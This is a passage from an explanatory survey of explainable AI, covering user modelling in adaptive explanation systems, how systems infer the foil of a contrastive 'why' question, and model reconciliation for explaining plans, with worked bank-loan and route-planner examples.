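The system updates the traits with a dynamic Bayesian network, which repeats the calculation above at every turn. It starts from the previous estimate and allows for the chance that the trait has changed since. It then multiplies the probability of each level by how likely the latest feedback would be at that level, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. The traits also affect one another. For example, greater expertise lowers the expected load, because an experienced player has less new information to take in.

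Some of this evidence is weak. The link between expertise and positive feedback comes from an earlier study, in which people who rated themselves as more expert gave more positive feedback. The system may therefore mistake a beginner for an expert if the beginner clicks the smiling face after every sentence out of politeness.

SNAPE-PM chooses what to say next using a Markov decision process, which models a situation as a set of states, the actions possible in each, the probability that an action leads to another state, and a reward for taking it. Here the state includes what the user has understood so far, whether a question is waiting for an answer, and the four traits. The system can introduce a fact, deepen one it has already introduced, or answer a question, each in several ways. For example, it could state the rule about choosing pieces plainly, or contrast it with chess, where you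 choose your own. The contrast works better for experts and may confuse a novice.

The rewards influence the order in which the system presents facts. Introducing a fact earns a higher reward if the user already understands the facts it depends on, and when deepening, the system favours a fact close to the one it has just mentioned. The system simulates many possible continuations and picks the most promising next step. After each piece of feedback, it builds a new decision process from the revised partner model, which is why the researchers call the process non-stationary. It plans one block of related facts at a time to keep this fast enough for conversation.

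Robrecht and colleagues first tried the system on five simulated users. It developed a distinct way of explaining for each, which shows that the partner model changes what the system does. *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026), a later journal article, tests whether these changes help people understand more. In an online study, one of three versions of the system explained Quarto to each of 199 participants. The baseline stated each fact once and accepted no feedback. The second version accepted feedback and tracked the user's knowledge, but kept the four traits fixed. The third used the whole partner model. Participants then answered 32 questions, some about the rules and some about what to do in a particular position.

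| | Baseline | Tracks knowledge | Tracks knowledge and traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of turns | 80 | 147 | 146 |
| General understanding compared with baseline | – | No significant difference (p = 0.194) | Higher (p = 0.028) |
| Deep understanding compared with baseline | – | No significant difference (p = 0.238) | Higher (p = 0.036) |

The results don't establish the article's conclusion that tracking the traits lets the system explain more effectively and efficiently than tracking knowledge alone. The knowledge-tracking version scored between the other two and did not differ significantly from either, and the two adaptive versions took almost the same number of turns. The full version beat the baseline, but its users received nearly twice as many turns and could ask questions, so some or all of the gain may have come from repetition. A fairer comparison would give another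 group equally long explanations with the repetitions chosen at random.

Participants felt more in control with both adaptive versions, but found the baseline more consistent. They also rated the full version as less structured and less relevant than the baseline. One possible reason is that SNAPE-PM sometimes explained something else before answering a user's question, without saying why. It did this when the answer was complicated and the user hadn't yet understood the facts it depended on.

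SNAPE-PM also doesn't use some of the best evidence a user can give. Remarks such as "I often play board games" or "Slow down" don't affect the traits, and the system can't ask users about their experience.

### What language models pick up

A language model can take such remarks into account without anyone writing a rule for them. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues showed that a model also represents information about the user that it may never state. They studied the chat version of Llama 2, a 2023 model that is now long out of date. They recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally, as it read conversations, and trained simple classifiers on them. The classifiers could identify the user's age group, gender, level of education and social class. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a different kind of user, the model's answers changed.

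This amounts to an unwritten stereotype. A developer could correct KNOME's table directly, whereas finding the same information in a language model takes a trained classifier. Education is also a poor guide to which particular concepts someone knows. A chemist with a doctorate may never have heard of a generalized variable, which a teenager who writes LISP for fun may use every day. The conversations Chen and colleagues used for training were synthetic, written by language models playing users of each kind, and real people probably show less clearly which kind they are.

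Researchers have since had a language model, GPT-4-Turbo, read conversations and rate each user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. People then checked a sample of the ratings. The agreement between the model and human readers is encouraging, but both see only what the user chose to write, and human tutors are poor judges of what their pupils know even when teaching them face to face. A stricter test would be to have the model predict which questions a particular user can answer, and then ask the user those questions.

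The 2026 journal article identifies a related gap in research on GPT-4. The model can write for a given audience, but it is unclear how it would work out which audience a user belongs to. A test that tells the model to write for a novice measures how well it does so, but not whether it can recognise a novice.

### Remembering a user for weeks

A robot that works alongside the same people for months can also draw on what it told them in earlier conversations. In *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025) gave this kind of memory to two robots, one that helps in a kitchen and one that patrols a hospital ward. After each explanation, a language model lists what the user has learned from it, in sentences such as "The robot can be obstructed by obstacles", and the robot stores each sentence with the date.

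The robot also allows for forgetting. It takes the probability that the user still remembers something after time *t* to be e^(−λt), where λ sets how fast memory fades and may differ between, say, young and elderly users. If the probability is 0.90 after a week, it will be about 0.64 after 30 days. The robot shortens its explanation more when the user is likely to remember the relevant facts.

Most of the difficulty lies in finding those facts. Gebellí and colleagues compared searching the memory with the user's question, with the robot's record of recent events, and with a complete explanation that a language model had already drafted. The third method then shortens the draft only if the search finds something relevant. The table shows how much shorter the explanations became on average, at a medium setting for how close a match had to be.

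| Search the memory with | Familiar topic, after a week | New topic, after a week | Familiar topic, after a month | New topic, after a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's question | 34.8% | 32.4% | 28.6% | 25.2% |
| The robot's record of events | 45.7% | 26.2% | 39.6% | 20.7% |
| A drafted explanation | 39.0% | 2.5% | 25.8% | 4.3% |

Searching with the question worked badly because it cut explanations of new topics almost as much as explanations of familiar ones. A question such as "Why didn't you pick the apple?" doesn't state the cause. The apple may have been out of reach, or the robot may not have seen it, and the user may know about one problem and not the other. The drafted explanation names the cause, so by searching with it the robot can check whether the user has met that cause before. Even so, this method found only about half of the relevant memories at the medium setting.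 Missing a memory is the safer kind of error, because the robot repeats something the user knows rather than leaving out something they need.

Gebellí and colleagues ran these tests on simulated conversations, so the percentages measure length, not understanding. The memory also depends on TAILOR's assumption that people know what they have been told. The language model fills the memory from the robot's explanation without using the user's reply, so a nurse who stopped listening halfway through gets the same entries as one who followed every word.

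Gebellí and colleagues propose storing an initial probability with each entry, so that the robot could also record things users have seen for themselves. The same field could hold the result of a calculation like the one for "OK". If the nurse said only "OK", the robot would start at 0.69, and a month later the estimate would be 0.69 × 0.64, or 0.44. The nurse would then more likely than not lack the knowledge, so the robot should explain again in full.

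## How can a system tell which contrast a "why" question intends?

A robot that knew exactly what a nurse remembered could still answer a question she hadn't asked. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he supposedly replied that banks were where the money was. In the philosopher Alan Garfinkel's version, a priest wants to know why Sutton robs banks instead of living honestly, but Sutton explains why he robs banks instead of other places. His answer is true but addresses the wrong foil. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) begin *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* with the same reply, then test how people work out which foil a questioner means.

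### The parts of a why-question

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, takes the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" It could ask why it was Adam who ate it, why he chose the apple over other fruit, or why he ate it when he could have handed it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" explains why he didn't hand it back, but not why he passed over the other fruit. Van Fraassen therefore represents a why-question by three things, Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩:

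- P is the topic, the statement that the questioner wants explained.
- X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes the topic. The other members are the foils.
- R is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of reason counts as an answer.

The relevance relation matters even when the foil is obvious. A father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on, and the son says that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. The son has the right contrast, on rather than off, but his father presumably wanted a reason such as "we're expecting company". If the two were rewiring the house and the father feared a short circuit, the son's answer would be good. A bank that tells an applicant only that her credit score fell below the cut-off probably also has the right contrast but gives the wrong kind of reason.

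Anyone who answers a why-question accepts that the topic is true and the foils are false. If either assumption is wrong, the right response is to correct the question. An applicant who asks why the bank refused her, when it hasn't decided yet, needs to hear that first.

The same wording can also have an answer under one contrast class but not under another. In van Fraassen's example, a mother asks why her eldest son, alone among her sons, has paresis, a late complication of syphilis. The answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But if she has just heard that all the members of his country club had untreated syphilis, she seems to be asking why he has paresis and the other members don't. His syphilis doesn't explain that difference, because they had it too.

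Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen had no adequate way to restrict the relevance relation. If any relation is allowed, almost any fact can count as an explanation in some context. A designer can still use the theory to list what a system needs to find out, but has to decide separately which kinds of reason to allow.

### What the answer has to cite

Peter Lipton proposed a stricter test, the difference condition, in 1990. To explain why P happened rather than Q, an answer must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with Elizabeth, who opened a door because she was hot. Being hot explains why she opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, because it is a reason to do either.

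In *Causal Explanation* (1986), David Lewis similarly holds that a contrastive answer leaves out whatever would also have been in the foil's history. For example, he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because Monash University invited him. The answer leaves out his liking for places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains, because that would also have been part of the history of a visit to any of the other cities.

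Lipton thought Lewis's test accepted too many explanations. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still not have been part of the history of a trip to Oxford, so the test would accept it as an explanation. But it would not explain why he chose Melbourne rather than Oxford. Lipton's condition rules it out because the Oxford invitation corresponds to the one from Monash.

Not everyone accepts that every explanation needs a foil. Lewis distinguishes contrastive questions from plain ones, which ask for information about an event's causes. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* reports that Van Bouwel and Weber also deny that plain questions have a hidden foil, and think these questions call for an unbroken chain of causes over time. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) gives the example "Why does a magnet attract metal?", which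 someone might ask out of curiosity.

One reply is that a questioner can always contrast an event with its not happening. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* points out that even "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can be rephrased as a contrast without any apparent change in meaning. This reply preserves the theory but makes it less useful, because "rather than not" rules out few causes. Almost any cause of the magnet's pull helps explain why it attracts metal rather than not. When a question seems to have no more specific contrast, a system would do better to explain how the thing works, as TAILOR did for novices.

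Lewis's best argument for keeping plain questions concerns chance. Suppose the route planner finds that the hill road and the lake road are equally fast, and picks the hill road at random. If a driver asks why it chose the hills rather than the lake, the planner has nothing to cite, because everything before the random choice would have been the same either way. It can still answer the plain question of why it chose the hills by describing how it narrowed the options to two.

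Lewis thinks a chance outcome has no contrastive explanation, however unequal the probabilities are. Sober holds, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, that a probabilistic hypothesis can't explain why one outcome occurred rather than another that the hypothesis made at least as likely. If the planner had been set to favour the hills nine times out of ten, Lewis would still say that no contrastive explanation exists, but Sober's limit wouldn't rule one out.

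### One refusal, three foils

The difference condition is easiest to apply when the rules are known. In an invented example, a bank's system grants a loan if the applicant's total monthly repayments, including those on the new loan, would be at most 40% of their income. If the total would be higher, the system offers a smaller loan to anyone who has held an account for at least a year and refuses everyone else. One applicant earns $3,000 a month, already repays $900, and wants a loan that would add $500 a month. Her repayments would be 47% of her income, and she opened her account three months ago, so the system refuses her.

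A loan applicant who asks why a system made its decision may have expected the full loan or hoped for a smaller one. Or she may be thinking of a colleague on the same salary who got the same loan.

Tim Miller defined contrastive causes precisely enough in 2021 for a program to separate these cases. He used a structural model M, a set of equations that work out each variable from others. The circumstances of a particular case are u, the fact is φ and the foil is ψ. A partial cause is any part of a complete cause. Miller's definition pairs the actual values of some variables, X = x, with other values they might have had, X = x′. The pair is a contrastive cause of φ rather than ψ if:

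1. X = x is a partial cause of φ in (M, u).
2. ψ is false in (M, u).
3. Under some hypothetical change to the model, X = x′ would be a partial cause of ψ.
4. Every variable in X has a different value in x and x′.
5. X leaves out no variable that meets the other conditions.

The fourth condition is Lipton's requirement of a difference. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) calls this the counterfactual variant, because the foil didn't happen. Miller also defined a bi-factual variant, in which both events happened, each in its own circumstances. The applicant's question about her colleague is bi-factual, since she is asking what caused her refusal, what caused the colleague's approval, and where those causes differ.

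| Foil | What to cite | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The full loan | Repayments would take 47% of her income, and the limit is 40% | The age of her account, which plays no part in full approval |
| A smaller loan | Her account is three months old, and the bank requires a year | Her high repayments, which everyone who gets a smaller offer also has |
| Her colleague's loan | She already repays $900 a month, and her colleague repays $200 | Her income and the size of the loan, which are the same for both |

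Condition 3 removes the age of her account from the first answer because account age, whatever its value, does not help to cause full approval. Condition 4 removes the high repayments from the second answer because they are the same in the fact and the foil.

The first answer gives her several ways to change the result. She would meet the 40% limit with an income of $3,500, existing repayments of $700, or a new loan costing $300 a month. The third answer covers only her existing debts. If her colleague had the same debts but earned $4,000, the bank would have to cite income instead. The bank also has to keep the colleague's finances private, perhaps by telling the applicant that someone with her salary and smaller debts would have got the loan.

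Miller then defines an explanation relative to an epistemic state K, the set of situations the listener considers possible. An explanation must tell the listener something that is not already true in every situation in K. If the applicant already knows that her repayments would take 47% of her income, repeating the figure explains nothing, and the system should tell her about the limit. A system therefore still needs its user model after it has found the right foil.

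### Clues to an unstated foil

*Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) notes that causes that explain a fact against one foil usually don't explain it against another. The bank's system should therefore look for clues about which foil the user intends before it answers.

The word a person stresses can indicate which contrast they intend. Lewis notes that if someone asks why he *flew* to Brisbane, he should say that he had too little time for the train, not why he wanted to go there. Similarly, a loan applicant who asks "Why did you turn *me* down?" seems to be comparing themselves with somebody else. Typed questions usually lose the stress, though the wording may make up for it. "Why did you turn me down completely?" suggests that the applicant hoped for a smaller loan. But people also stress words because they are upset, so an applicant who angrily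 stresses "me" may not be comparing themselves with anyone.

If the wording doesn't help, the system can assume that the user expected whatever normally happens. Hilton and Ben Slugoski argued in 1986 that people explain an event by what was abnormal about it, which makes the normal case the default foil. Cheng and Novick (1991) group Hilton's later work with Ann McGill's (1989), which also explains events by how they differ from a background that depends on the context. Cheng and Novick's own model compares how probable the effect is with and without a possible cause, within a set of events picked out by the context.

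The choice of set can change the answer. Among the bank's applicants with repayments over the limit, the system refuses everyone with a new account and nobody with an old one, so a new account raises the probability of refusal by 1 − 0 = 1. Among applicants under the limit, the system refuses nobody, so a new account raises the probability by 0.

The applicant may not have expected the bank's usual outcome. If most people get the full loan, the system would assume that she expected it too, but someone with heavy debts may have been hoping for a smaller offer.

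Earlier turns in the conversation can correct this. If the user asked a minute ago whether the bank ever lends less than people request, she probably has the smaller loan in mind. PEA also relied on the conversation, taking a bare "Why?" to refer to its latest point. But the user may have moved on, and a system that follows the last topic would then answer a question she has dropped.

What the user already knows is another clue. The priest obviously knew that banks contain money, so he was unlikely to be asking about that. If the user already knows the answer for one foil, they probably meant another. This works only if the user model is right. If the system wrongly records that the applicant knows about the 40% limit, it may reject the foil she had in mind.

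The system could ask the applicant, "Were you expecting the full loan, or a smaller offer?" This takes an extra turn, and the question may suggest a foil she didn't have in mind. If she was comparing her result with her colleague's, she might still pick one of the two options because they are the only ones offered.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) avoids guessing by combining the reasons for every valid foil when the user names none. BDI agents are programs that choose actions using beliefs, desires and intentions. Their plans form a tree, with points where they choose between branches. A valid foil is an action that the agent didn't take but could have taken first on another branch from the same choice point. To explain why it fetched its own card and not someone else's, an agent in one example cites its belief about its own card and its preference for using it.

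For the first two foils at the bank, this would produce a short answer that mentions both the repayments and the new account. With many foils, the user would again have to search a list. Van Fraassen also gives a reason to doubt that such a list forms one explanation. A doctor might explain a death on the road by the victim's bleeding, a barrister by the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder by a faulty brake, and a town planner by tall shrubs at the corner. The carriage-builder takes the shrubs as given and imagines better brakes, while the planner does the reverse. A system that combines answers should at least tell the user which alternative each reason rules out.

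### Do people and language models pick the same foil?

Besch and Gerstenberg tested some of these clues on 200 people. They wrote 15 short stories, each followed by an event and three possible foils. In one, Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would work better than opening the window. Then Sally opens the window, and someone asks why.

About 50 people said which foil they thought the questioner had in mind. Three other groups of about the same size chose from the same alternatives but answered different questions. Besch and Gerstenberg compared how often each group picked each alternative.

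| What the group judged | Correlation with the foils people chose |
|---|---|
| What could happen next, before reading the outcome | 0.58 |
| What was closest to the actual event | 0.62 |
| What could have happened instead | 0.82 |

The outcome seems to change what people find surprising. Before anyone acts, a reader may expect Frank to do so, since he is the one who wants cooler air. Once Sally has opened the window, she evidently wants to cool the room or help Frank, and the most likely foil is that she turns on the air conditioning. So a system that records what the user expected beforehand should revise that expectation after the outcome.

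The 0.82 is less impressive than it looks, because "What could have happened instead?" almost asks for the foil directly. The stories also had no real questioner, so the experiment measured which foil most people would choose and can't show whether they would have correctly identified the one a particular person meant. All the questions were written, so it didn't test the effect of stressing a word in speech.

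Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same tasks to four language models, 50 times for each story. This table shows how often a model's most common choice matched people's.

| Model | Stories matched, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 |

Random guessing among three options would match most people's choice in about five stories. GPT-5.2 did much better than chance, but it preferred a different foil from most people in a third of the stories. The models' judgements of what could have happened instead also did not reliably predict the foils they chose. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people may need to state the foil when they ask a chatbot why.

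That is sensible advice for anyone using these models in this way. But the test shows only their first guesses, because each model had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning first or asking a question. None of the four is among the strongest models any more. A chatbot in conversation would also have the user's earlier messages, and these might be enough to show which contrast the bank's applicant meant.

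### Explaining against a given foil

Many programs that produce contrastive explanations leave the choice of foil to someone else. An early example in machine learning is the foil tree, described in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (van der Waa and colleagues, 2018), which explains why a model put a case in one class rather than another, the foil. The method trains a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests, to separate the foil class from everything else. It finds the leaf, or end point, where the case falls, and then the closest leaf that belongs to the foil class. The explanation consists of the tests that lead to the foil's leaf but not to the case's leaf, with overlapping tests merged.

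At the bank, someone would have to tell the program whether the foil was "full loan" or "smaller loan". The tree for a full loan would presumably test repayments, and the tree for a smaller loan would also test the age of the account. On three standard classification tasks, the explanations were shorter than a full list of features and matched the original model closely. But the method compares classes, so it couldn't explain why a particular colleague got the loan.

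Other programs choose the foil themselves by taking the class the model ranks closest to its answer. Besch and Gerstenberg's results suggest this is a mediocre guide, since closeness predicted people's foils less well than did judgements of what could have happened instead. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, object that a foil chosen this way depends on the model and may have little to do with how the user sees the task. They predict what a person would have chosen and explain why the system chose its answer instead.

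### Predicting the choice a person would have made

Participants picked the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. Natalie, for example, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes exercising indoors in a group. The system recommends pilates but predicts that many people would choose resistance training.

To make that prediction, Buçinca and colleagues collected choices that people made without help. They trained a simple model to learn how much weight these people gave to an exercise's intensity, its benefits, and whether it suited the person's preferences. A second model learned an expert's weights in the same way. The foil is the exercise, other than the one the system recommends, that scores highest on the first model's weights.

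The system then compares the two exercises feature by feature, using the expert's weights:

difference = (weight × match for the recommended exercise) − (weight × match for the foil).

A positive difference favours the recommendation and a negative one favours the foil. For Natalie, resistance training is better for building muscle and pilates is better for flexibility. The language model GPT-4 turned these differences into sentences and added background knowledge, such as how pilates improves flexibility. It left out intensity and her preference for groups, which a conventional explanation would have listed.

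Buçinca and colleagues recruited 800 people online and analysed the results of 628. Each person did five tasks alone, 14 under one of five conditions, and five more alone. One group had no AI. A second saw the AI's recommendation with a conventional explanation, which the researchers call unilateral because it considers only the recommended exercise. A third saw a contrastive explanation with the predicted foil, and a fourth saw one with a random foil. The fifth group chose first, then saw an explanation that used their choice as the foil. The simulated AI was right in about 71% of cases.

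| Condition | Correct answers afterwards, without AI | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Unilateral explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Person's own choice as foil | 43% | 59% |
| Predicted foil | 47% | 58% |

The percentages for learning are adjusted for people's initial performance. People who saw the predicted foil learned significantly more than those who saw unilateral explanations (p = 0.02), though the effect was modest (0.35 standard deviations). They were about as accurate while using the AI (56% compared with 58%) and felt that they had more choice.

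The comparison with the group that had no AI is less reliable. Buçinca and colleagues removed people who scored below 20% or kept choosing the same exercise, but only from the groups that had AI. This may have made those groups look better than the one without it, but it shouldn't much affect comparisons between types of explanation.

It is also unclear how much the right foil mattered, because the predicted foil's advantage over a random one was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues suggest that even a random exercise was a reasonable alternative, whereas a random medical treatment might be absurd. They also think a model of each individual would predict better than their single model of the average person, since people's choices varied widely.

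But the group that chose first already had a perfect foil, and it did not learn significantly more than the group with unilateral explanations. If people learn because the explanation addresses their own reasoning, this group should have learned the most. One difference is that they saw a unilateral explanation whenever they agreed with the AI. They also felt less competent and less free to choose than people who saw the predicted foil, perhaps because the system seemed to be grading their choices. A system that asks users for their foil may also make them feel less competent and less free to choose.

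Another possible reason the predicted foil helped is that it was the most tempting wrong answer, and participants saw on screen that many people would choose it. That is useful to learners whether or not they would have chosen it themselves. A future experiment could test this by showing some people their own mistakes before they decide and showing others the most common ones.

None of the explanations protected people from bad advice. When the AI was wrong, people with AI support answered correctly 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it. In those cases, the recommended exercise was the wrong answer that people found most tempting, and the foil was an even worse one. The comparison between them could therefore be accurate even though both exercises were wrong. Someone who wanted to know why the AI hadn't chosen the best exercise would have learned nothing from it.

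## How can one explanation answer both the user's beliefs and the contrast?

Buçinca and colleagues predicted people's foils from other people's choices, but a route planner can often predict a driver's foil from that driver's own beliefs, because the foil is usually the option that seems best given those beliefs. The first driver had the bridge in mind because they thought it was open. The planner can also infer a belief from a foil, since a driver who asks "Why not the bridge?" probably thinks it is open. Telling this driver about the closure both corrects the belief and answers the contrast.

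### Correcting the beliefs that make a plan look wrong

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues turned this idea into a problem a computer can solve. Model reconciliation means explaining a plan by correcting whichever of the user's beliefs make it look wrong. A planning model describes the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, including what each one requires, changes and costs. The planner and the user each have such a model, and the user's may contain mistakes.

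Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, or infinity if the plan would fail there, and let best(M) be the cost of the cheapest plan in M. The planner's plan is optimal in its own model, so C(π, M_planner) = best(M_planner). The plan needs explaining when something else looks cheaper to the user:

C(π, M_user) > best(M_user)

An explanation is a set of corrections that turns M_user into an updated model, M_new. Every correction has to bring the user's model closer to the planner's, which stops the method from justifying a plan with statements the planner knows are false. The explanation is complete if

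C(π, M_new) = best(M_new)

Chakraborti and colleagues look for the smallest complete explanation. Such an explanation answers the user's contrast even if the user never names a foil, because once the user has it, no alternative looks better to them. A later textbook, *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), starts from the question "Why plan π?", which names no foil.

One example is Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A user who knows none of this wonders why the robot tucks its arm before carrying a block across the room. The user only needs to know that moving requires a tucked arm.

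That explanation may stop working, though, if the user later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso. They will then expect a separate crouching action, because they still don't know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction can make the plan look wrong again. For Fetch, the smallest monotonic explanation is that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it.

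To find the smallest complete explanation, the program starts from the user's model and tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on. Each time, it works out the best plan in the corrected model and stops if the planner's plan is just as good. It saves time by first trying corrections to actions in the planner's plan or in the plan that currently looks best to the user, since other corrections can't change how those two plans compare.

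The search can still be very slow. Ten differences between the models allow 1,024 combinations of corrections, and the program has to solve a planning problem for each one it tries. One block-stacking problem took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. The explanations were often short. With ten differences, two or three corrections were enough for the block-stacking problems, and one or two for problems about a planetary rover. But delivery problems with five differences needed four or five corrections, so the explanations left out at most one difference. A faster version with rougher checks sometimes stopped at three corrections when a complete explanation needed five.

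Chakraborti and colleagues simulated the users in these tests by randomly deleting parts of the planner's model, so the results show how long the explanations are but not whether people understand them.

### Three drivers and one hill road

The route planner's problem is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the bridge is closed, the hill road takes 30 minutes and the motorway takes 40. Drivers A and B are the two who asked about the hill road at the start, and driver C holds both of their mistaken beliefs. The table shows what each driver believes, with times in minutes.

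| | Bridge | Hill road | Motorway | Looks best | Smallest complete explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | closed | 30 | 40 | hill road | – |
| Driver A | 20 | 30 | 40 | bridge | The bridge is closed |
| Driver B | closed | 50 | 40 | motorway | The hill road takes 30 minutes |
| Driver C | 20 | 50 | 40 | bridge | The bridge is closed, and the hill road takes 30 minutes |

A and B each need one correction, but C needs two before the hill road looks best. If the planner corrects only C's estimate for the hill road, the bridge still looks best at 20 minutes. If it corrects only C's belief about the bridge, C will prefer the motorway at 40 minutes to the hill road at 50.

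But C asks the same question as A, "Why not the bridge?", and "The bridge is closed" fully answers it for both. The foil reveals only the mistake that made the bridge the first choice. C's mistake about the hill road stays hidden as long as C thinks the bridge is open.

In a one-shot explanation, the planner must either correct only one of C's two mistakes or tell A something A already knows. In a dialogue, it can mention the closure and wait. C will probably ask "Then why not the motorway?", and the planner can then correct the second mistake. But C might just say "OK" and take the motorway without asking.

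A planner can have more than one complete explanation to choose from. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that several explanations can tie for smallest, and that users value some more than others even when they are equivalent in theory.

Some foils come from a preference rather than a mistake. A driver may prefer the motorway because the bends on the hill road make a passenger carsick. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats a contrastive question as an extra constraint on the plan. If the driver asks "Why not the motorway?", the planner can plan again with the motorway included and report that this takes 40 minutes, ten more than the hill road. The driver can then decide whether comfort is worth the extra ten minutes. The planner can do this without knowing the driver's beliefs, but driver B would discover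 the mistake about the hill road only if the planner gave both times.

In its original form, model reconciliation, as described by Chakraborti and colleagues, assumes that the planner already has the user's full model and that the user can find the best plan in a model as well as the planner can. Comparing three routes is easy, but few people could find the best plan for a rover with hundreds of possible actions.

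### What the foil reveals about the user's level of detail

Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*, remove the need to know the user's model in advance. They assume the user's model is the planner's model with some facts left out. The planner arranges the possible user models in a lattice, a network in which each step up leaves out one more fact.

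In their example, a Mars rover returns to its lander to recharge before it samples a rock, because sampling requires a battery level above 75%. The user asks why it doesn't go straight to the rock. That route would work only in a model without the battery requirement, so the planner rules out every possible user model that includes it. The user could have any of the remaining models, but an explanation that works for the least detailed one also works for the others. The planner can therefore explain the battery requirement and leave out unrelated details, such as the rover's storage space.

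If the user raises several foils, the planner searches for the set of facts that refutes them all with the fewest changes to the user's model. A fact that affects many actions requires more changes. A faster, greedy method repeatedly picks the fact that requires the fewest changes per foil it refutes.

Sreedharan and colleagues tested this on 30 problems in each of five standard planning domains. The table gives average costs and search times when the user raised four foils.

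| Domain | Cost of explaining everything | Cheapest explanation | Greedy explanation | Exact search | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartending | 90.7 | 17.2 | 18.5 | 25 s | 10 s |
| Rover | 192.8 | 10.9 | 11.4 | 204 s | 49 s |
| Satellite | 62.7 | 43.3 | 43.9 | 19 s | 6 s |
| Woodworking | 154.0 | 28.6 | 30.4 | 25 s | 12 s |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 220.7 | 136.4 | 141.9 | 9 s | 5 s |

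The greedy method lost very little, but the benefit of a selective explanation varied widely. For the rover, the least demanding explanation took about 6% as much effort as explaining everything, compared with 62% in Sokoban.

They also demonstrated the approach on a robot that puts away groceries. The robot needs a person's help with a jar of sugar because it can't find a workable way to pick the jar up and place it on a high shelf. A naive user asks why the robot doesn't finish the job itself, and is told that it can't reach. An expert suggests a particular grasp, and is told that gripping the jar that low would make the arm hit the table. The wording of each foil shows how much the user knows about robot arms, so the planner doesn't have to ask.

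Neither this demonstration nor the tests measured whether anyone understood the explanations. The method also assumes that the user's model is incomplete but never wrong, so, like an overlay, it can't represent driver B's belief that the hill road takes 50 minutes. An explanation only has to refute the foils that the user has raised, so driver C would hear only about the bridge.

### Talking a plan through

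When a user's question names a foil, a system can assess that alternative as well as give a reason for its recommendation. Haller's *Planning Text about Plans Interactively* describes a route adviser from the 1990s called the Interactive Discourse Planner (IDP). A user asks whether to take Maple Road or Sheridan Drive to a shopping mall, and IDP recommends Maple. If the user asks "Why?", IDP says that Maple avoids heavy traffic. If the user asks "Why not go on Sheridan?", IDP first says that Sheridan is possible, then gives the traffic as the reason to prefer Maple.

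IDP tracks which facts behind its advice the user doesn't know, according to its user model. When the user asks a question, IDP looks for a way to extend its explanation that supplies one of these facts, using the question to guide where it adds something.

Moore and Swartout's planner made a separate plan for each answer, whereas IDP treats the whole conversation as one plan to get the user to adopt the route. *Recognizing Digressive Questions During Interactive Generation* (Haller, 1994) shows how this helps IDP detect when a question digresses from that purpose. If the user asks why traffic is heavy, IDP says that it is rush hour and returns to its recommendation with "as I was saying". But if the user asks this before IDP has mentioned traffic, IDP replies "Huh?", even though it has the answer and a driver could easily know about the traffic already.

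Haller assumes that the system's knowledge is correct and that users believe whatever it tells them. She considers this reasonable for giving directions but not for tutoring or working together on a task. Driver B could ask IDP a question but couldn't object that the hill road takes 50 minutes.

*Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a dialogue that allows such objections. The user can ask for a reason, the system can support a claim, either can refute the other, and either can say that they understand. Neither has access to the other's beliefs. The dialogue ends when the user has no more questions or objections.

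With this method, the planner could tell driver C that the bridge is closed and that the hill road is faster than the motorway. C would object that the hill road takes 50 minutes, and the planner would reply that it takes 30. The dialogue would reveal both mistakes, even if the planner started with no model of C.

Vasileiou and colleagues prove that every such dialogue ends and that every finished dialogue succeeds. The proof of success is weaker than it sounds, because it assumes that the user adopts the system's reasons and drops any beliefs that conflict with them. They justify this assumption by saying that the dialogue is about the system's reasoning, and that a user can understand a decision without agreeing with it. In their worked example, the user raises a final objection that the system can't answer, and the dialogue still counts as a success. If driver B were right about the hill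 road, the dialogue could count as a success even if the planner's error were never corrected.

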